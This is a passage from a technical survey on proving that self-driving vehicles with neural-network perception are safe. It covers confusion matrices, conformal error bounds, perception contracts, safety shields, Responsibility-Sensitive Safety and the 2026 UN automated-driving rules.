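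Another way to model the camera is to use an image-generating network, as in some of the proofs about perception alone. Habeeb and colleagues mention work that replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network. This network learns from example images to generate similar ones for a given position of the vehicle. For a taxiing aircraft, the network's inputs could be the distance from the centre line, the angle, and perhaps two numbers that vary the light and the state of the tarmac. The verifier then has to handle four inputs instead of 216,000.

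The generator can reproduce stains and shadows that nobody would model by hand, but if its training images contain no wet tarmac, the proof probably doesn't cover wet tarmac. The danger is greater if the perception network learned from the same recordings, because the proof then leaves out the conditions in which that network is least reliable.

### Testing the sensor model

All of these proofs assume that, for every state the car can reach, the model's set of readings includes whatever the real sensor would report. To test this, an engineer can put the vehicle at a position measured with an independent instrument, take a reading and check whether it is in the model's set for that position. The test requires no knowledge of the network. A single reading outside the set disproves the assumption, as one scan of a shiny surface would have done in Ivanov's corridor.

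Yang and Rinard describe a related check for use while driving. For each new image, the software looks for a tile whose pixel ranges contain it, and flags the image if there is none. It can skip most tiles because the proven error bound keeps the true position close to the network's estimate. This check is weaker than one at a measured position because it accepts any image that fits some tile, including one in which a reflection made one stretch of road look exactly like another.

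In a second experiment, Yang and Rinard classified road signs from 1,024 lidar beams with Gaussian noise. Such noise has no limit, so they widened each beam's range by five standard deviations. All the beams then stay within their ranges in about 99.94 per cent of scans. Over 70 scans, as in the racing car's 7-second run, the chance that at least one scan has a beam outside its range is about 4 per cent if the scans are independent. The proof doesn't cover such scans, though most would do no harm.

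When a reading fails the test, the obvious fix is to enlarge the model to include such readings. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the real crashes in simulation by deleting five beams at random near the bend. A proof covering these failures would have to allow for all 20,349 ways to choose five beams out of 21 at every step. It would probably fail, and rightly, because the team could not train a network that drove safely with beams missing.

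Driving tests show how well a simulation's overall conclusions hold in the real world. Habeeb and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and others in which 93.3 per cent of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track, and 62.5 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. A sensor model that passes every test may still omit a reading that nobody has recorded, so testing can only put a probable upper limit on how often the model is wrong.

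## Replacing the network with a measured bound on its errors

The readings that an engineer takes at known positions to test a sensor model can also make the model unnecessary. The engineer passes each reading through the network and records the percept with the true position. With enough entries, the record shows how often the percept is wrong, or by how much. A proof about the rest of the vehicle can then use this summary of the errors in place of the camera and the network.

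The network can be any size because its weights don't have to be analysed. This approach also doesn't need a geometric description of the scene. The measurements include the effects of glare, dirt and reflections if they occurred while the data was being collected. But the resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on that data. It doesn't cover every input, so the camera may still take a picture that leads to a crash.

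### Counting mistakes on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues took this approach with Boeing's taxiing aircraft. They divided the permitted distances from the centre line into five bands and the permitted headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often each true band produced each estimate. Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix. This is the one for headings:

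| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become the probabilities in a Markov chain. At each step, the chain draws an estimate at random from the row for the true state. The controller picks an action for that estimate, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next true state.

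In an invented example, a controller turns the aircraft by one band, to the left if the estimate is "right" and to the right if the estimate is "left". The aircraft starts straight, and after one step it is heading right with probability 0.304. If TaxiNet misclassifies this as a left heading, which has probability 0.107, the controller turns the aircraft further right and past its 35-degree limit. The chance of failing at the second step is 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives a total chance of failure of about 10 per cent by the fourth step.

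Every failure in this example involves the mistake that TaxiNet made in 211 images. The 2,287 errors on straight headings make the aircraft swerve but can't by themselves take it past the limit. Both kinds of error count equally against the network's overall heading accuracy of 70 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that TaxiNet never confuses the left and right sides of the centre line, but it does confuse left and right headings, as the table shows.

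Their own model also tracks the distance from the line. PRISM, a program that analyses such chains, took less than a tenth of a second to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. To keep the model simple, they treat errors in distance and heading as independent, although a smear on the lens would probably affect both.

They also added a guard that checks each image while the aircraft is moving. The guard looks for patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. About 82 per cent of the images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard lowered the computed probability of an accident, because TaxiNet is more accurate on the images that pass.

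The percentages in the table are estimates. With 211 errors in 1,972 images, the true rate could plausibly be from 9.3 to 12.1 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to work out how such uncertainty affects the probability of an accident, but it could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but a true rate of up to 0.14 per cent would be consistent with that. In the invented example, an aircraft heading left can't turn past its limit only because this error is given zero probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as "average-case".

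### Mistakes that come in runs

The chain draws a new estimate at every step, regardless of the previous one, so it leaves out errors that persist from frame to frame, such as those caused by glare. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames, and the car can brake in time unless the detector misses three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of three misses is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one encounter in 8,000. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector misses either all three frames or none, and the probability is 0.05, or one encounter in 20. Testing on separate images can't distinguish these cases, because the miss rate is 5 per cent in both.

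The guard on the taxiing aircraft has the same weakness. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.6 per cent if checks fail independently, but that could approach 18 per cent if the cause is dirt on the lens, because the next image will probably fail too. Păsăreanu and colleagues report a very small chance of handing over control, but their result assumes that checks fail independently.

Much of the correlation comes from conditions that last for many frames. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 1 per cent of frames in clear weather and 41 per cent in fog, and one encounter in ten happens in fog. The average miss rate is again 5 per cent. Even if the frames are independent within each kind of weather, the probability of three misses in a row is about 0.1 × 0.41³, or 0.7 per cent, which is 55 times the probability calculated from the average rate alone.

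This is a good reason to measure each condition separately, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) do in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They build a probabilistic summary of the network for each environment condition and combine the summaries. They also give a proof rule that bounds the probability of an error however the conditions vary, so nobody has to estimate how often fog occurs. In the example, such a bound would have to allow for fog throughout, which gives 0.41³, or about 7 per cent. The proof doesn't cover conditions for which nobody has collected data.

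An engineer can also measure the remaining correlation from video. If 60 per cent of misses are followed by another miss, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.8 per cent. The Markov chain's state must also record whether the last frame was a miss, like the flag for lasting glare in the parking model.

### Perception contracts

Another response is to require that every error stay within a bound, in which case the order of the errors no longer matters. A perception contract is a stated bound on perception error, given the true state, that suffices for the rest of the system to be safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with the help of an invariant, a set of safe states in which a suitable controller can always keep the car. For each state in the invariant, the contract lists the percepts it allows. It must meet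 two conditions:

- correctness: whichever allowed percept the controller receives, the car's next state is still in the invariant;
- conformance: in every environment the contract covers, the real camera and network produce only allowed percepts.

The earlier example of a car in its lane shows how to derive a contract. From $x$ metres off centre and with a perception error of $e$, the car moves to $(x-e)/2$, which must be within 1 metre of the centre. This is certain if

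$$|e| \le 2 - |x|$$

The car can therefore tolerate an error of 2 metres at the centre of the lane but only 1 metre at the edge of its permitted range. Deriving this limit takes no knowledge of the network, and the people who train the network can use the limit as a target.

Correctness concerns only the controller and the car's motion, so an engineer can prove it. Conformance is a claim about the network in the real world, and according to Miao and colleagues, earlier work on contracts checked it only against data. Computing an error bound from the network itself only partly solves this problem. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compute how much a disturbance to the image can change the network's estimate, but they assume the estimate is exactly right without a disturbance.

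On the road, the car's true state is unknown, so its software can't check whether a percept meets the contract. Miao and colleagues' software therefore uses the contract to find every state in which the percept is possible, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. If the camera puts the car ahead at 20 metres and the error may be up to 6 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 14 metres.

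Their theorem states that this keeps the car safe if the contract holds and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking for the car ahead fits the second condition well, since braking hard enough for a gap of 14 metres is also enough for 20. Lane keeping fits it badly, because Miao and colleagues suggest measuring risk by the distance from the lane centre, and a sharp left turn that saves a car at the right edge would take a car near the left edge out of its lane.

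Tests of the method in the CARLA simulator used a car that follows another while keeping to its lane. One network detected the vehicle ahead and another the lane markings. The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception the car was safe in all 54, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

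The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45, and the corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 12 scenarios, the logs showed that the car's true state was at times outside the set the software had computed. Another neural network, trained on 5,000 examples, produced these sets, which contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time on test data.

The theorem requires 100 per cent. If misses were independent, a run of 100 frames would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting that requirement. The 33 rescued scenarios are evidence that acting on the riskiest state works well in this simulator, but the theorem doesn't explain most of them.

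### Ninety-nine errors and a bound

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

Suppose the parking car estimates its position with a camera, and an engineer measures the error on 99 separate occasions and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, from below all the others to above them all. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest. If the 95th smallest is 0.3 metres, a proof about the parking car can use 0.3 metres as its error bound. In general, for $N$ past errors and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the error whose place in the order is

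$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

This works for any network and any distribution of errors, whether bell-shaped or mostly zeros with a few enormous values. It requires only that the 100 errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but successive frames from one drive generally don't, because an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

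The 95 per cent is an average over all the samples the engineer might have collected. Some samples happen to contain too few large errors. About one in 40 samples of 99 independent errors would give a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of future errors.

A drive also has many steps. To keep the total chance of failure over 20 steps to at most 5 per cent, an engineer can allow each step a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This works because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), even if the errors are correlated. But the formula then gives a finite bound only if $(N+1) \times 0.0025$ is at least 1, so the engineer needs at least 399 measured errors for each step. The same 399 drives can provide the errors for every step. With exactly 399, the bound for each step is the largest error measured at that step.

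The number of drives required grows with the length of each drive. An hour-long drive at ten decisions a second has 36,000 steps, and the same calculation puts the requirement at 719,999 such drives.

Calibrating on whole drives needs far less data. The engineer records the largest error in each of 99 drives and uses the 95th smallest of these values as the bound. Every error in the next drive is within this bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The drives must be exchangeable, but the errors within a drive can be correlated in any way, so runs of bad frames no longer invalidate the result. The bound is usually larger than one for a single frame, because it must cover the largest error in nearly every drive.

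With $N$ calibration drives, neither method can support a failure probability smaller than $1/(N+1)$. An engineer therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration drives to get a bound that fails in at most one drive in a million.

### Error bounds that depend on the car's position

A single error bound for the whole drive has to be large enough for the most difficult part. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and gives each its own bound, calculated from the largest error in that region during each calibration run. The regions share the allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, so the union bound adds up a few regions instead of dozens of time steps. If the probability is split equally, a 90-step drive requires at least 1,799 calibration runs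 with one bound per step, but only 139 with seven regions.

A search program chooses the borders between regions and, in most of the tests, the shares too. Geng and colleagues use separate runs for this search and for setting the bounds. If they used the same runs for both, the search would choose borders that happened to suit the errors in those runs, and the bounds would be too small. A reachability tool then computes where the car can go if each error may take any value within its region's bound.

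They tried this on two problems. In mountain car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to roll back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. A network estimates its position from blurred images. In the other problem, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using 21 lidar distances. A filter combines the network's successive estimates with a model of the car's motion. For each problem, the researchers generated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They compared their method with bounds that vary with time instead of position. The table gives the size of the smallest reachable sets each method achieved, measured by adding up their widths over all steps for mountain car and their areas for the racing car.

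| Problem | Error bound varies with | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Position (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car | Time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | Position (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Position-based bounds make the mountain car's reachable sets 21 per cent smaller, but the computation takes five times as long because the reachable set often straddles a border and the tool has to follow each side separately. For the racing car, the sets are only half a per cent smaller, and the proven distance from the walls rises from about 20 to 21 centimetres. The position-based bounds also held in more of the racing car's test runs, even though they gave slightly smaller sets.

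The car is guaranteed to stay within the computed sets for the whole run with a probability of at least 95 per cent over the random starting point and the random errors. A racing run lasts five seconds, so an hour of driving contains 720 of them, and the car could leave the sets in 36 of these on average and still meet the guarantee. It would not necessarily crash, since the sets are larger than the region it occupies, but the proof would no longer cover it.

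Geng and colleagues do not describe any runs with a physical car. Measured bounds could in principle account for the shiny surfaces that caused crashes in Ivanov and colleagues' corridor tests, because missing lidar readings would show up as large errors. But the engineer would have to collect the calibration runs in a corridor with such surfaces.

### New surroundings and new controllers

All of these bounds depend on the car meeting the same mix of situations as it did during calibration. Researchers call a change in that mix a distribution shift. In the mountain car study, the network had learned from sharp images, but the calibration and test runs used equally blurred ones, so the blur was a shift for the network but not for the error bounds. The good test results therefore don't show how the bounds would hold up in conditions missing from the calibration data.

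Changing the controller can also cause a shift. Suppose a bound covers 98 per cent of errors on open tarmac and 68 per cent beside a wall, and the car spent a tenth of its calibration time beside walls. The bound then covers 95 per cent of errors overall, as intended. If a new controller parks more tightly and spends half its time beside walls, the bound covers only 83 per cent of errors, even though the network and the weather are the same.

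Geng and colleagues avoid this by collecting their runs with the same controller they verify, but any later change to the controller requires new runs. Confusion matrices are less sensitive to the choice of controller, because each row describes one true state however often the vehicle visits it. The controller can still affect the errors within a band. TaxiNet's bands are 3.2 metres wide, and a controller that keeps the aircraft near one edge of a band may get errors that differ from the band's average.

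The results of Miao and colleagues may include an effect of this kind. They collected their examples with a safe controller, then tested the correction with three controllers on the same roads in the same weather. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios for each controller, the correction made all 15 safe for one, 12 for another and only six for the third, possibly because each controller took the car to different positions, some of them rare in the examples. The controllers may also differ in how much error they can tolerate.

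Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure how far a proof still applies in a new environment. They first build a Markov model in which each uncertain probability is an interval. For the taxiing aircraft, the chance of mistaking a right heading for a left one could be anywhere from 9.3 to 12.1 per cent, instead of exactly 10.7. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour across all values in the intervals.

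The last step applies Bayes' rule to data from the new environment to get a distribution over the error rates there. It then computes how much of that distribution falls inside the intervals. For example, an engineer might conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the car has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying safe in the new environment.

The taxiing figures show how much data this can take. Suppose that at a new airport the network makes the same mistake in 20 of 200 images. That rate, 10 per cent, is inside the interval, but with so few images the confidence that the true rate is inside it is just under 50 per cent, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand. If the network makes the mistake in 40 of 200 images, the confidence falls almost to zero. It would also fall almost to zero if the network made no mistakes, because a rate near zero is outside the interval too. A low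 confidence therefore means that the old proof doesn't apply, and the new airport may be either more or less dangerous.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a camera-based version of mountain car. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from shifted ones. Someone has to collect data in the new environment before the car relies on the proof there, so the method offers no protection the first time the car drives in fog.

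### Blocking actions while the car is driving

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from the controller's choices at each step. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) first constructs one for a vehicle that always knows its true state. For each state and action, the paper computes the lowest achievable probability of an accident within the next few steps. The shield allows the action if this probability is no higher than a limit λ.

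Conformal prediction then makes the network output a set of possible states instead of one. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If an image could show a taxiing aircraft heading either straight or right, the shield might allow a left turn or no turn but block a right turn. If the aircraft could be heading sharply left or sharply right, there may be no action that is safe in both cases. The vehicle then has to stop, take another picture or call for help.

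For a vehicle with perfect perception that never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of an accident within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{n}$$

This bound is weak unless λ is tiny. With λ at 10 per cent, the strictest limit tested, the bound allows an accident probability of 96 per cent over 30 steps. Keeping it below 1 per cent would require a λ of about 0.03 per cent, and a shield that strict would block many more actions.

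The experiments used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft, with 5,500 camera images and the same 15 combinations of distance and heading. The researchers replaced the camera and network with a confusion matrix whose columns are sets of states, and used PRISM to compute the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck with no permitted action. Raising the conformal probability from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95 per cent, it was more likely to complete its run than a robot whose shield trusted a single estimate, but at the higher settings it was less likely to, because it got stuck so often.

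The theorem does not apply to these robots, because their perception is imperfect. There isn't yet a guarantee for even a single step. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot doesn't visit positions at random, so the 95 per cent may not hold where it drives. Scarbro and colleagues suggest driving with the shield, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating. Each round changes the shield and therefore the positions the robot visits. The researchers leave to future work whether this procedure can establish the guarantee.

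## What manufacturers can use and what regulators ask for

Measured error bounds need fresh data whenever the car or its surroundings change. So does the simplest evidence of safety, a long record of driving without serious accidents, and that record takes far longer to build than the error bounds take to measure.

### Ten fatal accidents' worth of driving

Wachenfeld and Winner (2016), in *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers on German motorways. That is about ten times the distance people drive on those motorways for each fatal accident, which is about 662 million kilometres. The estimate assumes that the car is twice as safe as human drivers and that the test should have a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement at the 5 per cent significance level.

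The figure is easy to check if fatal accidents happen independently. Over 6.62 billion kilometres, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average and the safer car would have five. Four or fewer would be convincing evidence that the car is safer, because human drivers would have so few only 2.9 per cent of the time. But the safer car has only a 44 per cent chance of having four or fewer.

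*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, puts the robotaxi fleets of China and the United States at 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle drove 200 kilometres a day, together they would need just over 11 years to cover the distance. Their software would change many times in those years, and someone would have to decide whether kilometres driven with earlier versions still counted.

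Less serious crashes are more frequent, so their rate can be measured sooner. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries. This is good evidence about Waymo's cars in the cities where they drove. However, Waymo could collect it only after putting driverless cars on public roads, so a manufacturer seeking its first approval needs another kind of evidence.

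### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved identical technical rules for automated driving under two international agreements. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Twelve parties voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

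Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules start at Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car asks. Cruise control and lane-keeping aids remain under other rules. GlobalAutoRegs and UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), describe the main duties of a manufacturer:

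- run an audited safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life;
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, using test environments that meet criteria for credibility;
- submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use;
- monitor the vehicles after sale, report on their performance and equip them to record safety data.

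The car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human and pose no unreasonable risk. A verifier cannot check either requirement directly. For the parking car, a manufacturer might claim that the car will not hit anyone in a particular garage. An engineer could divide this into three smaller claims: the position estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the controller stops in time despite any error up to that size, and the brakes deliver the assumed force. Measurements would support the first claim, a proof the second and track tests the third. The manufacturer would still have to argue that these claims together amount to driving as well as a competent and careful human.

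None of these accounts of the rules lists formal proof as a duty, and neither does the outline of the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the United States' vehicle safety regulator. The rules therefore do not seem to require formal proof, but they probably permit it, because a safety case can draw on many kinds of evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

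A proof could not replace the tests, though. The law firm Shoosmiths points out in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single validation method is sufficient.

### When the rules take effect

Press reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. UN News expected this about a month after the vote, while François Guichard, a UN official working on the rules, told AFP that he expected it in January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. It gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. With the 62 members that AFP reports, 13 objections would block it.

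The global regulation has been in the UN's registry since 24 June, but the members of the 1998 agreement still have to adopt it into their own law. NHTSA says each member is expected to start this process for all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until 31 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposed chapter covers safety cases and another covers verification with advanced testing methods.

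China has published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for cars at Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

### Four engineering standards

Manufacturers also use industry standards to organise the work behind a safety case.

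ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. It grades functions by risk and recommends, but does not require, formal verification of software at the two highest of its four grades.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A typical case is a camera's neural network that works as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog.

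ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the approach of both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers topics such as choosing training data and monitoring a network in use.

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and how an independent assessor should review it. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or a minimum number of test kilometres.

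### A proof that starts from correct perception

The easiest part of a self-driving car to prove safe is usually the rule that turns percepts into actions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. One rule gives the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead:

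$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

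Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car can brake at 8. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 400/16 = 25 metres. The rear car reaches 21 metres per second before it starts braking. It covers 10.25 metres in that time and another 55.1 metres while braking. It therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

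The gap is smallest once both cars have stopped, because the rear car is never slower than the front car while both are moving. If there is still a gap then, the cars never touched. The proof also covers every milder combination of acceleration and braking, and a computer in the car can evaluate the formula at each step.

It assumes that the car knows the gap and both speeds. If the measured distance may be up to 2 metres too long, the simplest correction is to require a measured gap of 42.4 metres. Other errors enter the formula in different places:

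| Departure from the original figures | Measured gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Distance overestimated by 2 m | 42.4 m |
| Front car's speed overestimated by 1 m/s | 42.8 m |
| Braking front car recognised 0.3 s late | 50.0 m |
| All three errors together | 54.4 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |

Late recognition requires a larger margin than the errors in distance and speed combined. At ten frames per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds is only three missed frames. If the network never detects the vehicle, no margin helps, because there is no measured gap to add it to.

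The corrected rule works like a perception contract because the proof holds for any network whose errors stay within these limits. If a conformal bound indicates that errors stay within the limits on 95 per cent of drives, the proof covers only those drives.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem. They propose combining sensing systems whose errors are nearly independent, so that each system needs much less testing than the combination would. For example, if two systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a hazard and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 100 million cases. But fog that blinds a camera can also weaken a lidar, and then multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates how often both systems miss the hazard.

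The braking figures are also assumptions. A front car that hits a stationary lorry decelerates at much more than 8 metres per second squared. If it stopped instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 65.4 metres instead of 40.4. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such a model should state, but leaves the values to manufacturers and regulators.

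RSS also needs a percept as input. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed studying whether the UN rules need changes for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its paper raises concerns about limited visibility into decisions and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. An engineer could supply the percept by adding a separate perception system that measures the gap, and let an RSS program override the model. The proof would cover that override, as long as the second perception system was accurate enough.

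### Letting the garage do the seeing

A manufacturer can also make assumptions easier to satisfy by narrowing the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. Driverless valet parking has an unusually narrow domain.

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz announced in November 2022 that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved their automated parking system for commercial use in the P6 garage at Stuttgart Airport. The driver gets out in a drop-off area and starts the parking with a phone. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the route and its surroundings, and the garage's system guides the empty car to a space. The European Commission's 2022 rules expressly allow for automated parking that uses the building's sensors.

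Low speed reduces the area that perception has to cover. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop. At an assumed garage speed of 1.5 metres per second, it needs about 1.03 metres and takes 0.875 seconds. Someone running at 4.5 metres per second covers 3.9 metres in that time, so the sensors must detect anyone within about 4 metres of the car's path, including a child between two parked cars. A ceiling camera can see into such a gap when the car's own camera can't.

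Fixed sensors also avoid some difficulties of a moving camera. The background stays the same, and the whole picture no longer turns when the car does. Engineers can place a car at surveyed positions throughout the garage and compare each estimate with the car's true position. Because the walls and lamps stay the same, next week's errors are likely to resemble last week's. This makes exchangeability, which conformal prediction requires, more plausible than on open roads.

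In this respect, the garage is closer than an ordinary road to the toy parking problem, where the network receives the car's coordinates directly. However, the garage's sensors still measure those coordinates with some error.

The approach adds the risk that the wireless link fails, in which case the car has to notice and stop without instructions. At 1.5 metres per second, each second of delay in noticing adds 1.5 metres to the distance it travels before stopping. A proof for one garage also can't be reused unchanged in another, because the pillars, lighting and sensor positions differ. A company that equips a hundred garages has to take measurements in each one, although the proof about the controller can stay the same if every garage meets the same error limits.

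### When the network changes

Manufacturers update perception networks to correct mistakes or handle new conditions, and an update can invalidate an existing proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) gives conditions under which a verifier can reuse the old proof and analyse only a small part of the problem again. The conditions cover a larger set of inputs and new weights from further training.

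One method stores the range of values that the old proof allowed after each layer. Suppose the proof showed that every value after layer three lies between 0 and 2, and that the remaining layers turn any such values into safe steering. If an update changes only the first three layers, the verifier only needs to show that their outputs still lie between 0 and 2. If the update changes every layer, the verifier can check separately that each layer maps the stored range before it into the stored range after it. These checks don't depend on each other, so several computers can run them at once.

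Another method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. In the earlier two-unit network, the steering correction never exceeds 0.5 for distances between −1 and 1, and the permitted limit is 0.6. The correction changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance, so it can rise by at most 0.1 between distances of 1 and 1.1. The old result therefore also shows that the correction stays within the limit for distances up to 1.1.

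A third method proves the property for a simplified network that covers a family of real ones. For example, suppose the weights on $x$ in the two-unit network may each lie between 0.96 and 1.04 instead of being exactly 1. The largest possible correction is then 0.58. The proof also holds for any later update that keeps both weights in this range and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and checking this takes two comparisons.

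Cheng and Yan tried their approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network finds the next point to drive towards from a camera image. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an update can fail them and still be safe. The conditions work best when further training changes the network only slightly. A manufacturer that trains a new network from scratch will probably have to start the proof again, because the new network's internal values need not resemble the old ones.

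The cost of an update also depends on which kind of proof the manufacturer used:

- A perception partition for a parking strategy has to be recomputed, and so does the strategy if any border has moved.
- A confusion matrix or conformal bound needs new measurements, since the old errors came from a different network.
- A proof that relies on a perception contract stays valid, but the new network needs a fresh check that it meets the contract.

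The last case gives manufacturers a practical reason to separate the proof about driving from the evidence about perception.

The UN forum has not settled how to handle updates of this kind. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, which would regulate AI through a company's procedures for data, development, verification and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one aim of the proposal is to avoid re-approving model updates. Manufacturers could then correct a dangerous error quickly. But an authority would mainly check that the company has a sound procedure for verifying each update, and it might never see the verification result for the network now in the car.

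### Assumptions an assessor can test

A proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true, so an assessor needs ways to test them. The checks below can reveal a false assumption, but none can show that an assumption holds everywhere.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Where it fails on the road | A check for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position gives one definite percept | An exact map of which positions the network confuses | Light, rain or dirt changes the image | Return to surveyed positions at different times and in different weather |
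| Each action has finitely many outcomes, and the moves keep regions flat-sided | Value iteration on a continuous area | The car steers along arcs, and tyre grip varies | Measure where real manoeuvres end and compare with the model |
| Discounted reward reflects safety | A search that is certain to stop | A late crash costs little | Recompute the strategy's crash probability without discounting |
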